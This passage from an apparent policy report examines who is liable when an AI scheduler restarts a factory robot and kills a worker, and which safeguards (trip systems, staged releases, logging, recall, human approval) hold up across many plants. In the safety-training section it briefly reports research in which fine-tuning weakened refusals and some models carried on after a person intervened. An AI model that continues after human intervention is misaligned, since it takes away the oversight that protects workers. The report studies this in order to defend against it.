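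The worker's family receives work-injury insurance and can claim any further compensation available under civil law. They could claim against the robot's maker or seller without proving carelessness, but they would have to show that the robot was defective. The family can therefore claim against most of the same companies under Chinese law as under EU law, although Chinese law lacks the directive's detailed presumptions about complex software.

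Officials are more likely to be held responsible in China than in the other three systems, but mainly for poor supervision. After the Liushenyu explosion, investigators looked into staff at the regional mine-safety regulator. An official who set the resin plant a target for AI could point out that the target never required the plant to restart a robot with someone inside. To hold that official responsible, an inquiry would need evidence of a more specific failure, such as pressing the plant to connect the scheduler before anyone had tested it.

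Safety guidelines from September 2026 give chief engineers at state coal companies the final say on major technical matters and require group leaders to inspect mines in person at least twice a year, according to Sxcoal's *China's safety regulator issues guidelines to strengthen work safety* (2026). They also require companies to let any worker order an evacuation when there are signs of danger. These rules would make it easier to find out who approved an AI system, and harder for a manager to blame a worker for stopping production.

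The same guidelines tell companies to speed up the use of robots for dangerous jobs and to test driverless haulage. A chief engineer could therefore face pressure to install a system and later be blamed for approving it. The State Council has called for tolerance of failed AI trials, but this would offer the engineer little protection because a policy opinion does not override the Work Safety Law.

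### Employers and manufacturers in the United States

The US safety regulator OSHA would investigate the contractor and the plant as employers. To penalise either, OSHA has to show that a safety standard applied, that the employer broke it, that workers were exposed to the danger, and that the employer knew of the violation or could have discovered it with reasonable care. OSHA could rely on its lockout standard, which exempts minor, routine tasks during production only if other measures protect the worker effectively.

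The penalties are small for a large company. In 2025 the maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. If a wilful violation causes a death, prosecutors can bring a criminal charge, but the maximum prison term for a first offence is six months.

Regina Elsea was killed at Ajin USA in Alabama when a robot restarted after she entered its station. Her death led to a rare criminal prosecution. The company pleaded guilty in 2020, and the court imposed a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution. The penalty was much heavier than in most OSHA cases, but it came four years after her death.

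Workers' compensation would pay the family benefits without proof of fault. In exchange, the family normally cannot sue the employer unless it intended the harm or, in some states, knew the harm was almost certain. Because a contractor employed this worker, the family might still be able to sue the plant, but some states give the plant the same protection as a direct employer.

Families often sue the companies that made or installed the equipment, as Robert Williams's family did after his death at Ford in 1979. After a robot killed Wanda Holbrook at a Michigan car-parts plant in 2015, her husband sued several companies, including the robot maker Fanuc and Prodomax, the integrator that had built the production line. The integrator is a likely defendant because robots often leave the manufacturer without the fence, sensors and control logic that make them safe in a particular cell.

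The family would have to prove that the product had a defective design, that its warnings were inadequate, or that a supplier was careless. Many states also require evidence that a safer design was reasonably practical, which would be fairly easy to show here because a restart button outside the cell and a sensor covering the whole floor are ordinary equipment. Holding the model's developer liable would be harder, because American courts disagree about whether software alone is a product, and the maker of a sound component usually isn't responsible for how another firm uses it.

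### Open-weight models and fine-tuning

Using an open-weight model can leave the integrator or vendor with most of the liability. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, and the original developer is not. It is less clear how courts will treat a model with free weights if its licence restricts use or its developer earns money from related services.

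Fine-tuning can make the plant a manufacturer under the directive if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and the plant then puts the product into use. Where safety rules set no other threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. Retraining the scheduler to recognise a new size of drum might not qualify, but training it to favour output so strongly that it restarts stopped machines probably would.

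A vendor can remain liable after a customer fine-tunes its model. If the vendor authorised the change, the change remains within its control, and it is also responsible for defects caused by its own updates. Making fine-tuning technically possible does not by itself count as consent. The European Union also treats a product as newly supplied when an update or continuous learning changes it substantially. Such an update in 2027 could therefore bring a robot cell installed in 2020 under the new directive.

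In South Korea and China, fine-tuning would not relieve the plant of its duties as an employer, and could be evidence that its managers controlled the scheduler. In the United States, fine-tuning would help the original developer argue that someone else created the defect. Investigators everywhere would want to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same inputs. If both ordered the restart, the fault probably existed before the plant changed anything.

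The table lists facts that would count heavily against each party in the resin-plant accident:

| Party | Damaging evidence |
|---|---|
| Model developer | It sold the model for machine control and hid a known fault |
| Scheduler vendor | Its software ignored the signal that someone was in the cell |
| Robot maker | The robot restarted despite a stop command |
| Integrator | It let the scheduler bypass a manual reset |
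| Plant and its managers | They retrained the model without reviewing the risks |
| Shift operator | The operator saw the worker and had time to cancel |
| Official | The official ordered the plant to skip a safety check |

Officials who set adoption targets are the least likely to be held liable. Their targets influence thousands of plants, but each firm chooses its own equipment and safeguards. The Korean Act covers public officials mainly as heads of organisations that run workplaces or public facilities, and American law largely protects officials from lawsuits over policy decisions.

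### Whether blame falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when a complex automated system fails, even if that person had little control. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

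One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. News reports stressed operators' mistakes, but the control room had no direct display of an important water level, and managers had put off dealing with a pipe that kept clogging. Elish also describes how regulators certify autopilots. They consider an autopilot to have worked correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can fail. A vendor could similarly say that the resin plant's scheduler worked as specified because the screen gave the operator ten seconds to stop it.

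Elish also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software errors caused massive overdoses in patients in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiry had already found fault with the manufacturer, and the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned.

Elish's argument is about public blame, not legal liability, so court decisions can test only whether the same pattern appears in law. Several recent Korean cases let us compare people at different levels of a company. 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026) covers the death of a worker repairing an airport towing tractor. 대구지방법원 영덕지원's *2023고단226* (2024) is a judgment about a construction death. 김's *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란* (2026) covers repeated deaths at a SeAH Besteel steelworks.

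| Case | Closer to the work | Further up |
|---|---|---|
| Towing tractor | Crew leader and safety manager: suspended sentences | Chief executive: acquitted under the Act |
| Construction site | Site manager: six months, suspended | Company head: acquitted under the Act |
| SeAH Besteel | Plant manager: two years, suspended | Chief executive: two years, suspended |
| Aricell | General manager: seven years | Chief executive: four years |

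The first two cases fit the pattern, while the others show that a law aimed at senior managers can spread responsibility further. The construction case is weaker evidence than it looks because the acquittal may have depended on the project's size. The contract was worth 4.2 billion won, and the Act initially exempted construction projects below 5 billion. At Aricell, the general manager was the chief executive's son, not a junior employee. All four cases attracted attention, so they can't show what usually happens.

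A court that convicts someone who worked close to the accident has not necessarily blamed the wrong person. A crew leader may have failed to make a machine safe despite having the authority to do so. Elish's argument applies best to someone like the resin plant's operator, who had ten seconds to decide while another alarm was sounding.

In one of the few decided cases involving a learned model, Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, although its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Police said the driver had been streaming a television programme, so the driver was partly at fault, but Uber had designed a job that required one person to watch a mostly reliable system for hours.

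A civil jury can divide the blame between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a Miami jury found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving a Tesla that was using its Autopilot software. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. That penalty is large enough to influence how the company designs its products.

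Both cases happened on public roads. None of the industrial cases discussed here depended on how a learned model behaved, so lawyers would have to argue by analogy if the resin plant's case went to court. More precedents will take time. The Aricell case took almost 28 months from the fire to a final ruling, and the Uber driver's plea came more than five years after the crash. Settlements and workers' compensation also resolve many claims without a court deciding what the software did.

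### The records an inquiry would need

To divide responsibility fairly, investigators would have to reconstruct the few seconds before the restart. The Machinery Regulation requires some of the records they would need, but mostly for safety systems:

| Record | Question it could answer | EU requirement from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Could the scheduler tell that someone was inside? | One year, for safety decisions by self-evolving systems |
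| Outputs | Did the scheduler or a person order the restart? | One year, for the same decisions |
| Model version | Had anyone tested this version? | Five years, for safety software |
| Approvals and overrides | What did the operator see and do? | Unclear |

The European Parliament notes that an outside body must assess self-evolving safety components, which can change their own behaviour, for example through machine learning. But if the vendor sells the scheduler as production software, it may fall outside both the assessment and the logging rules. The regulation requires a record of interventions for five years, but "interventions" probably refers to changes to the machine's software, not to an operator's decision to let a restart go ahead.

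Even the required records may be hard for a family to use. The regulation requires them only so that companies can prove compliance to national authorities, and it is unclear whether a court in a compensation case could order a company to disclose them. The family has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable, but a company may delete the data on safety decisions after one year.

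If the law required a log and the machine could not keep one, the court would presume the machine was defective. If the law required no log, the family would have to rely on another rule, which lets a court presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the family can show a defect is likely.

The Commission must add requirements by August 2028, and these should include the AI Act's rules on automatic logging and on reporting serious incidents. The list leaves out the Act's article on organisations that use high-risk AI, which requires them to monitor the system and keep the logs they control. Unless the Commission or national law fills this gap, the supplier may have to build in logging while the plant has no matching duty to keep the logs.

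The other three countries have no general rule requiring factories to keep this full set of AI records. Korean companies must keep written evidence of their safety management for five years. This would help show whether the chief executive had reviewed the scheduler's risks, but not why the scheduler restarted the robot. Chinese law forbids firms to falsify or destroy data from safety monitoring equipment, and doing so can be a crime if it creates a real danger of a serious accident. American employers must report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and companies that expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, but investigators would still lack any data that was never recorded.

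A partial log can also make the operator look more responsible than the evidence justifies. If the system recorded only that nobody pressed "cancel", the log would identify the operator but omit the alarm that was sounding, how many restarts the operator had already approved that day, and who chose the ten-second limit.

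## Which safeguards still work across millions of installations

Better logs would help investigators after an accident like the one in the robot cell, but they would not have prevented it. Many of the practices that do prevent accidents rely on skilled people. If an engineer needs two weeks to review each new AI connection, a refinery can easily manage the work, but reviewing one at each of a million sites would occupy about 43,000 engineers for a year. A safeguard for a large rollout therefore has to be effective and require little extra work for each new installation. The evidence supporting it also matters, as does whether it fails at one site or at all of them together.

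### Work done once for each model

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, to stop when told to and to indicate when they lack data. Every copy of the model has this safety training, so extending it to one more installation adds almost no cost. The equivalent for vision and prediction models is simpler. Developers add examples of emergencies to the training data or penalise a missed leak more heavily than a false alarm.

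The evidence for safety training is mixed, and it comes from chatbots and simulated tasks, not from plants. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, and in Tong and colleagues' tests, some models carried on after a person intervened. Every copy of a model has the same flaws in its safety training, and a developer can't stop a customer from weakening that training later. Safety training is worth having because it costs so little, but engineers shouldn't count on it when they calculate a plant's risk.

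Testing before release is cheap per site. If a vendor spends $2 million testing a model that a million sites install, the tests cost $2 per site. CISA and its partners recommend starting with simple simulations, then using realistic equipment, such as a real controller connected to a simulated process, and only then testing in production.

However, tests before release miss rare faults and local conditions. Thapa and colleagues note that researchers often assume a transparent model and a controlled test environment, whereas operators have vendor models they can't inspect, old equipment and few chances to stop for tests. Each site therefore needs its own short test. If the leak camera detects all of 59 releases of harmless vapour, the plant can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 similar leaks. A technician could do this in a day and repeat it after an update, though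 the result is reliable only to the extent that the test releases resemble real leaks.

### Protection that does not depend on the model

The resin reactor's trip system works in the same way whichever model runs the reactor. Suppose a plant has one demand every ten years and its protection fails on one demand in 100:

0.1 demands a year × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year

That is one accident every 1,000 years, which may seem remote to the owner of one plant. Across 100,000 plants it is 100 accidents a year. An AI optimiser can change that total a great deal without anyone touching the protection:

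| Situation | Accidents a year in 100,000 plants |
|---|---|
| No AI | 100 |
| The optimiser triples the demands | 300 |
| The optimiser halves the demands | 50 |
| Demands stay the same, but one in 100 comes from a fault that also disables the protection | 199 |

In the last row, a rare shared fault, such as a wrong reading from a thermometer that both the optimiser and the trip use, nearly doubles the number of accidents.

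To offset the tripled demands, the protection would have to fail no more than once in 300 demands. That might require a second valve or more frequent testing at each of the 100,000 plants. It would usually be cheaper for the vendor to set the optimiser to stay further from the trip point, because one software change would reach every plant.

Independent protection has the best evidence of any safeguard here. Engineers have decades of failure records for valves and sensors, and they can test a trip system at regular intervals. Most plants with dangerous processes already have one, so the main extra cost of adding AI is checking that the old assumptions still hold. The protection fails when someone leaves a bypass switched on or moves a sensor, as managers did at the Yangjiazhai mine. It also doesn't protect against hazards it wasn't designed to cover.

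Conventional software can also restrict what a model may change. Thapa and colleagues recommend combining such restrictions with approval gates and ways to undo an action, an approach they call "bounded deployment". They conclude that changes to the model alone are rarely the most effective defence, and favour measures that limit damage and let people intervene. This reasoning applies to mistakes as well as attacks.

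An engineer can design such limits once for a type of machine, and an integrator can check them at each site. The limits do not stop a harmful command that lies within them, such as the one that drained the leaking drum in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant. Limits that suit human operators may be too loose for software, because an optimiser could keep a reactor at its upper limit all year, whereas an operator might do so for an hour to finish a rush order.

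A plant also needs a way to run without the model. CISA recommends deciding in advance how poor an AI system's output must become before control returns to conventional automation or to people. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar safeguard for cars, in which a separate monitor detects when an AI component has failed and moves the vehicle to a safe state. In a factory, an oversensitive monitor would cause needless stops, and more people would have to enter robot cells.

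Falling back to a conventional controller is cheap where the old one is still in place, but expensive in a new plant that never had one. The handover is the riskiest moment because, if the AI optimiser has pushed a reactor close to its limit before failing, the conventional controller takes over with little margin. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* lists certifying handovers between cloud and local control as an unsolved problem. A plant could at least practise the handover by switching off its AI for a shift each month, which would also give operators some of the manual experience that Bainbridge thought they needed.

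### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published the fullest official advice on these practices on 3 December 2025. They wrote it for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, but most of it would also suit a chemical plant.

The guidance's firmest advice is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. The guidance does not define a safety decision, so what counts as one is open to argument. Jiu'an, the language model that China's mine-safety regulator uses to sort genuine gas alarms from false ones, seems to make such decisions. China was not among the countries that issued the guidance.

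The agencies also prefer one-way data flows. The plant sends readings out to a separate AI system, which has no standing connection back into the control network. This mainly protects against hackers, but it also limits what a faulty model can do. If the resin plant's optimiser ran on such a system, it could recommend a new temperature, but an operator would have to enter it. China's industry ministry, by contrast, wants "closed-loop execution" from machine tools.

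The agencies advise caution when AI controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They recommend keeping a person involved and checking the model against other sensors or against what staff can see, hear and feel. Before using AI at all, a firm should ask whether an established technology would do the job. The summary of NSA (2025) advises adding AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

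Several recommendations concern vendors. Buyers should ask for details of any AI inside a product, the option to run it without a constant internet connection, and the power to switch it off. Vendors that discover their AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately should tell customers. A large utility can put these demands into a contract, but a small manufacturer has little bargaining power. Trade associations or regulators could solve this by writing a standard contract.

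The guidance is voluntary and based on expert judgement. Its main worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed to the guidance, which may help explain why it covers network security more than the risk of machinery crushing people.

### Where the technical standards stand

Standards could turn some of this advice into requirements, because laws, insurers and customers often refer to them. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of IEC 61508, the main standard for functional safety. IEC (2026) lists among the main changes a clarification on AI and more detailed requirements for the competence of staff and the independence of the people who check safety work. These changes may help a buyer judge a supplier, but they do not provide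 a method for certifying a neural network.

Much of the detail on learned models will be in the companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part as a project that covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system. Most plants need guidance on the second, since they are more likely to put an ordinary trip system around an AI optimiser than to use a neural network to trigger the trip.

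Robot standards are further ahead, but they contain little about AI. ISO (2025) revised both parts of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the first part now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. The main changes listed in the two parts concern functional safety, cybersecurity and robots that work alongside people, but not AI.

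The second part, on complete robot cells, still affects AI because ISO now counts the task program as part of the robot application that the integrator has to make safe. A model that picks a new path for each object changes part of what the integrator checked, so the integrator would have to validate the whole range of paths the model can choose, or restrict that range with conventional safety functions.

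Heavy industry also has many of the conditions that the ISO standard leaves out. The standard excludes hazards from underground use, potentially explosive atmospheres and handling dangerous loads such as molten metal or acids, as well as the movement of robots mounted on mobile platforms. It covers a palletiser in a dry warehouse well, but an arm on a driverless truck that carries solvent drums through the resin plant would need several other standards.

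Safety standards cover humanoid and other self-balancing robots even less. When BSI proposed a new standard, it noted that these robots were already at work, although the standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not address their hazards. The resulting document, ISO 25785-1, is still a committee draft, and ISO plans to cover the robots' integration in a separate second part.

### Releasing, watching and recalling a fleet

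A vendor with thousands of customers can notice patterns that would not be visible at any single plant. In a staged release, the vendor installs a new model at some sites first and continues only if the results are good. A stopping rule specifies in advance which result will pause the expansion, so nobody has to argue for a pause after sales staff have promised delivery dates.

The vendor should count demands as well as accidents, because demands are far more common. Suppose the optimiser goes to 10,000 of the 100,000 plants for two weeks:

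| | Demand rate unchanged | Demand rate tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Expected demands | 38 | 115 |
| Expected accidents | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Even if the optimiser had tripled the number of demands, the chance of no accident in the two weeks would be nearly one in three. A rule that paused the release at 58 demands would almost certainly catch a tripling, and would pause only about one harmless release in 500. It would miss a 50 per cent rise about half the time, so the vendor would have to keep counting demands in later stages.

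Counting trips takes little work where trip systems already record their activations, but the vendor also needs to know the trip rate from before the AI was installed. The count can mislead if the first plants to get the AI are the best run, if the fault appears only in winter, or if managers don't report trips. A staged rollout also can't catch drift that begins a year later. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers everywhere at once, and it later promised to stagger such releases.

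Logs make the counts more useful because investigators can use them to see what the model did before each trip. CISA recommends recording times, inputs and outputs, and giving each AI system an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. A camera that saves a one-megabyte image every minute fills about half a terabyte a year, so storage is rarely the obstacle. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68 per cent of organisations could not clearly tell an AI agent's activity from a person's. In such an organisation, investigators might blame an operator for an agent's command.

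When a fault appears, a recall lets the vendor withdraw a version or restore the previous one at every site. Waymo can do this because it controls its whole fleet. A remote recall costs almost nothing per site, but the vendor needs a list of who runs which version. The developer of an open-weight model has no such list, because anyone can download the model, fine-tune it and sell it under another name.

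CISA recommends that buyers ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and for information on the AI models in the product. If every vendor and integrator passed these records on, a regulator could trace a flaw in a base model to the plants that depend on it. Without them, a recall would reach only the direct customers of the firm that found the flaw.

The channel for recalls also creates a security risk, since anyone who can switch off a model remotely may also be able to change it. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) explains that the EU's Machinery Regulation requires that connections to a machine not lead to hazardous situations, and that a draft standard, prEN 50742, covers how corrupted data could affect safety functions. Strict one-way links avoid the risk, but then someone has to update any model inside the plant network by hand. A recall also switches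 every affected plant to its fallback at once, so it works only if the plants have maintained their fallbacks.

### Incident reporting in aviation and in industry

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

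Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA runs the system because crews were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

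Aviation also has compulsory safeguards. Manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA, which can order all owners of a given aircraft type to inspect or repair their planes. A near miss in one country can therefore lead to a repair in another before anyone dies.

Industrial AI has only fragments of an incident-reporting system. CISA directs firms to a voluntary scheme for sharing information on AI cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities, but an optimiser that nearly overheats a reactor without an attacker doesn't fit that description. China has promised reporting guidelines in its manufacturing plan but given no date for them, and the EU's requirements for AI in machinery are not due until August 2028. Accident reports to workplace regulators rarely identify the software involved and are usually filed only after someone is hurt.

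In the example of 100,000 plants, the protection stops 99 demands for every one it misses, so plants would have many near misses to report. If they reported only one in ten, engineers would still have about ten warnings for each accident. A report might take an hour to write, and one useful report could help every user of the same model.

Voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report. Aviation has advantages that industry would struggle to copy, including a small number of aircraft types, an official register of every aircraft, and licensed staff with something to lose if they break the rules. A factory manager may not know which AI model is inside a machine, and may fear that a report will lose the plant its status as a benchmark firm or help a plaintiff in court. A reporting scheme for industrial AI would therefore need a neutral body to receive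 reports and some legal protection for the people who make them.

### Approving each action

Human approval is the only safeguard here that requires more human labor with every action the AI takes. If each of a million installations asks for ten approvals a day and each approval takes two minutes, reviewing them all requires about 42,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At a single site, the work takes only 20 minutes a day, so it is manageable if the AI asks rarely.

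Human approval protects less than the effort it takes would suggest, because people who approve one sound suggestion after another tend to stop checking. Firms still rely on it heavily. Koch and Wellbrock cite research in which companies had built impressive experimental agents but did not deploy them because they had no automatic way to verify the output. In many settings, the companies trusted only human checks.

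Human approval is best reserved for actions that are rare, serious and slow enough for someone to think about, such as restarting a robot after a person has entered its cell. The person approving the action also needs information that did not come from the model. Before a restart, an operator can check that the cell is empty by looking at all of it or by having to collect the last padlock, but not by reading the scheduler's message during a ten-second countdown.

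### What a small firm can do

A manufacturer with 40 employees has no safety engineer to calculate demand rates, but it can choose where to start using AI. In their paper on small and medium-sized companies, Koch and Wellbrock suggest starting with frequent digital tasks that are easy to check and do limited harm when they go wrong, and advise against starting with safety-critical production control. Their framework is based on a literature review and has not been tested in a field trial, but this advice takes little effort to follow.

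They describe three kinds of agent that a firm could adopt in turn. A "read-first" agent can search and draft but can't change records. A "prepare-and-approve" agent fills in a form or an order for someone to confirm. A "standard-case" agent handles narrow routine cases alone and passes everything unusual to a person. In the resin plant, the first might summarise shift notes, the second might draft a repair order for a pump, and the third might reorder gloves, all without needing a connection to the reactor.

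One recommendation is to keep a page for each agent that states its owner, its purpose, the data it can use, what it must never do and how to shut it down. A small firm can manage that, but it should not treat the off switch as its main protection. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that, under the machinery standards, even an emergency stop is a complement to other safeguards.

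Once AI controls machinery, the integrator has to do most of the safety work, because it has the expertise and can reuse a design for many customers. The second part of ISO 10218 runs to 223 pages and costs 227 Swiss francs, and few small manufacturers will study it. It calls for the integrator to deal with a robot cell's hazards from design and installation through maintenance and disposal. It also covers checks on guards and safety settings, interlocks on restarting, and a handbook on abnormal situations and remote interventions.

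An integrator that adds AI should also give the customer a short list of what the model can change, the model version it tested, and instructions for running without the model. It should demonstrate on site that the model can't restart a machine while someone is inside, and return to repeat the test after any update that affects movement. A buyer without engineers can still watch the demonstration and make the last payment depend on it.

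The weak point is a poor integrator, which may repeat the same mistake in hundreds of factories. Small buyers rarely find out about each other's problems, so insurers and regulators are better placed to spot the pattern. Shanghai and other governments that subsidise AI could pay for an independent check of each integrator's standard designs, which would cost much less than checking every factory separately.

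### Whether safeguards slow useful automation

Critics of such measures can fairly object that delay is expensive. Suppose the optimiser saves each of 100,000 plants $50,000 a year, and there is a one-in-four chance that it triples demands. If every plant waits six months, they lose $2.5 billion in savings. If they all install it at once and nobody notices the fault for six months, there are 25 extra accidents on average. Waiting therefore costs $100 million for each accident avoided, even if it is certain to reveal the fault.

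A two-week trial at 10,000 plants is much better value. Waiting for the results costs the other 90,000 plants about $170 million in savings, or roughly $7 million for each accident avoided. That is within the $6 million to $12 million that Ang and colleagues' figures imply for a single death, and an explosion may kill several people and destroy the plant. Most of the benefit comes from counting the demands, so even a government that wants to deploy quickly has good reason to fund the count.

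The objection is strongest when AI would take people out of dangerous work, because delay then means more injuries as well as lost savings. Some safeguards also lower output every day, which gives workers a reason to bypass them.

But missing safeguards can slow adoption too. BSI notes that industries find it difficult to adopt AI because functional-safety standards lack full requirements for it. Independent protection can also speed up later changes. Every update to a model weakens the evidence about that model, but the evidence about a separate trip system remains valid as long as the demand rate and the hazards stay the same. A plant with sound protection can therefore try a new optimiser sooner than one that depends on the optimiser being right.

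The practices differ most in what they cost to extend and in how they fail:

| Practice | Cost of one more installation | Evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Almost nothing | Mixed, from chatbots and simulations | In every copy, or after fine-tuning |
| Tests before release | Almost nothing, plus a short site test | Good for common faults | Misses rare faults and local conditions |
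| Independent protection | A review, or new equipment | Strong, from decades of use | Tampering, shared faults, more demands |
| Limits on commands | Some engineering time | Moderate, mostly from simulations | Harmful commands within the limits |
| Fallback to ordinary control | Low if the old controller remains | Little for AI handovers | Late handover or lost skills |
| Staged release | Low if plants count trips | Sound theory, common in software | Slow drift, unrepresentative first sites |
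| Logging | Low | Good for investigations | False inputs, missing identities |
| Incident reporting | About an hour per report | Strong in aviation, little for industrial AI | Fear of blame |
| Recall | Almost nothing remotely, a visit otherwise | Good for fleets under one vendor | Unknown users, no working fallback |
| Human approval | Staff time for every action | Weak for frequent approvals | Routine acceptance |
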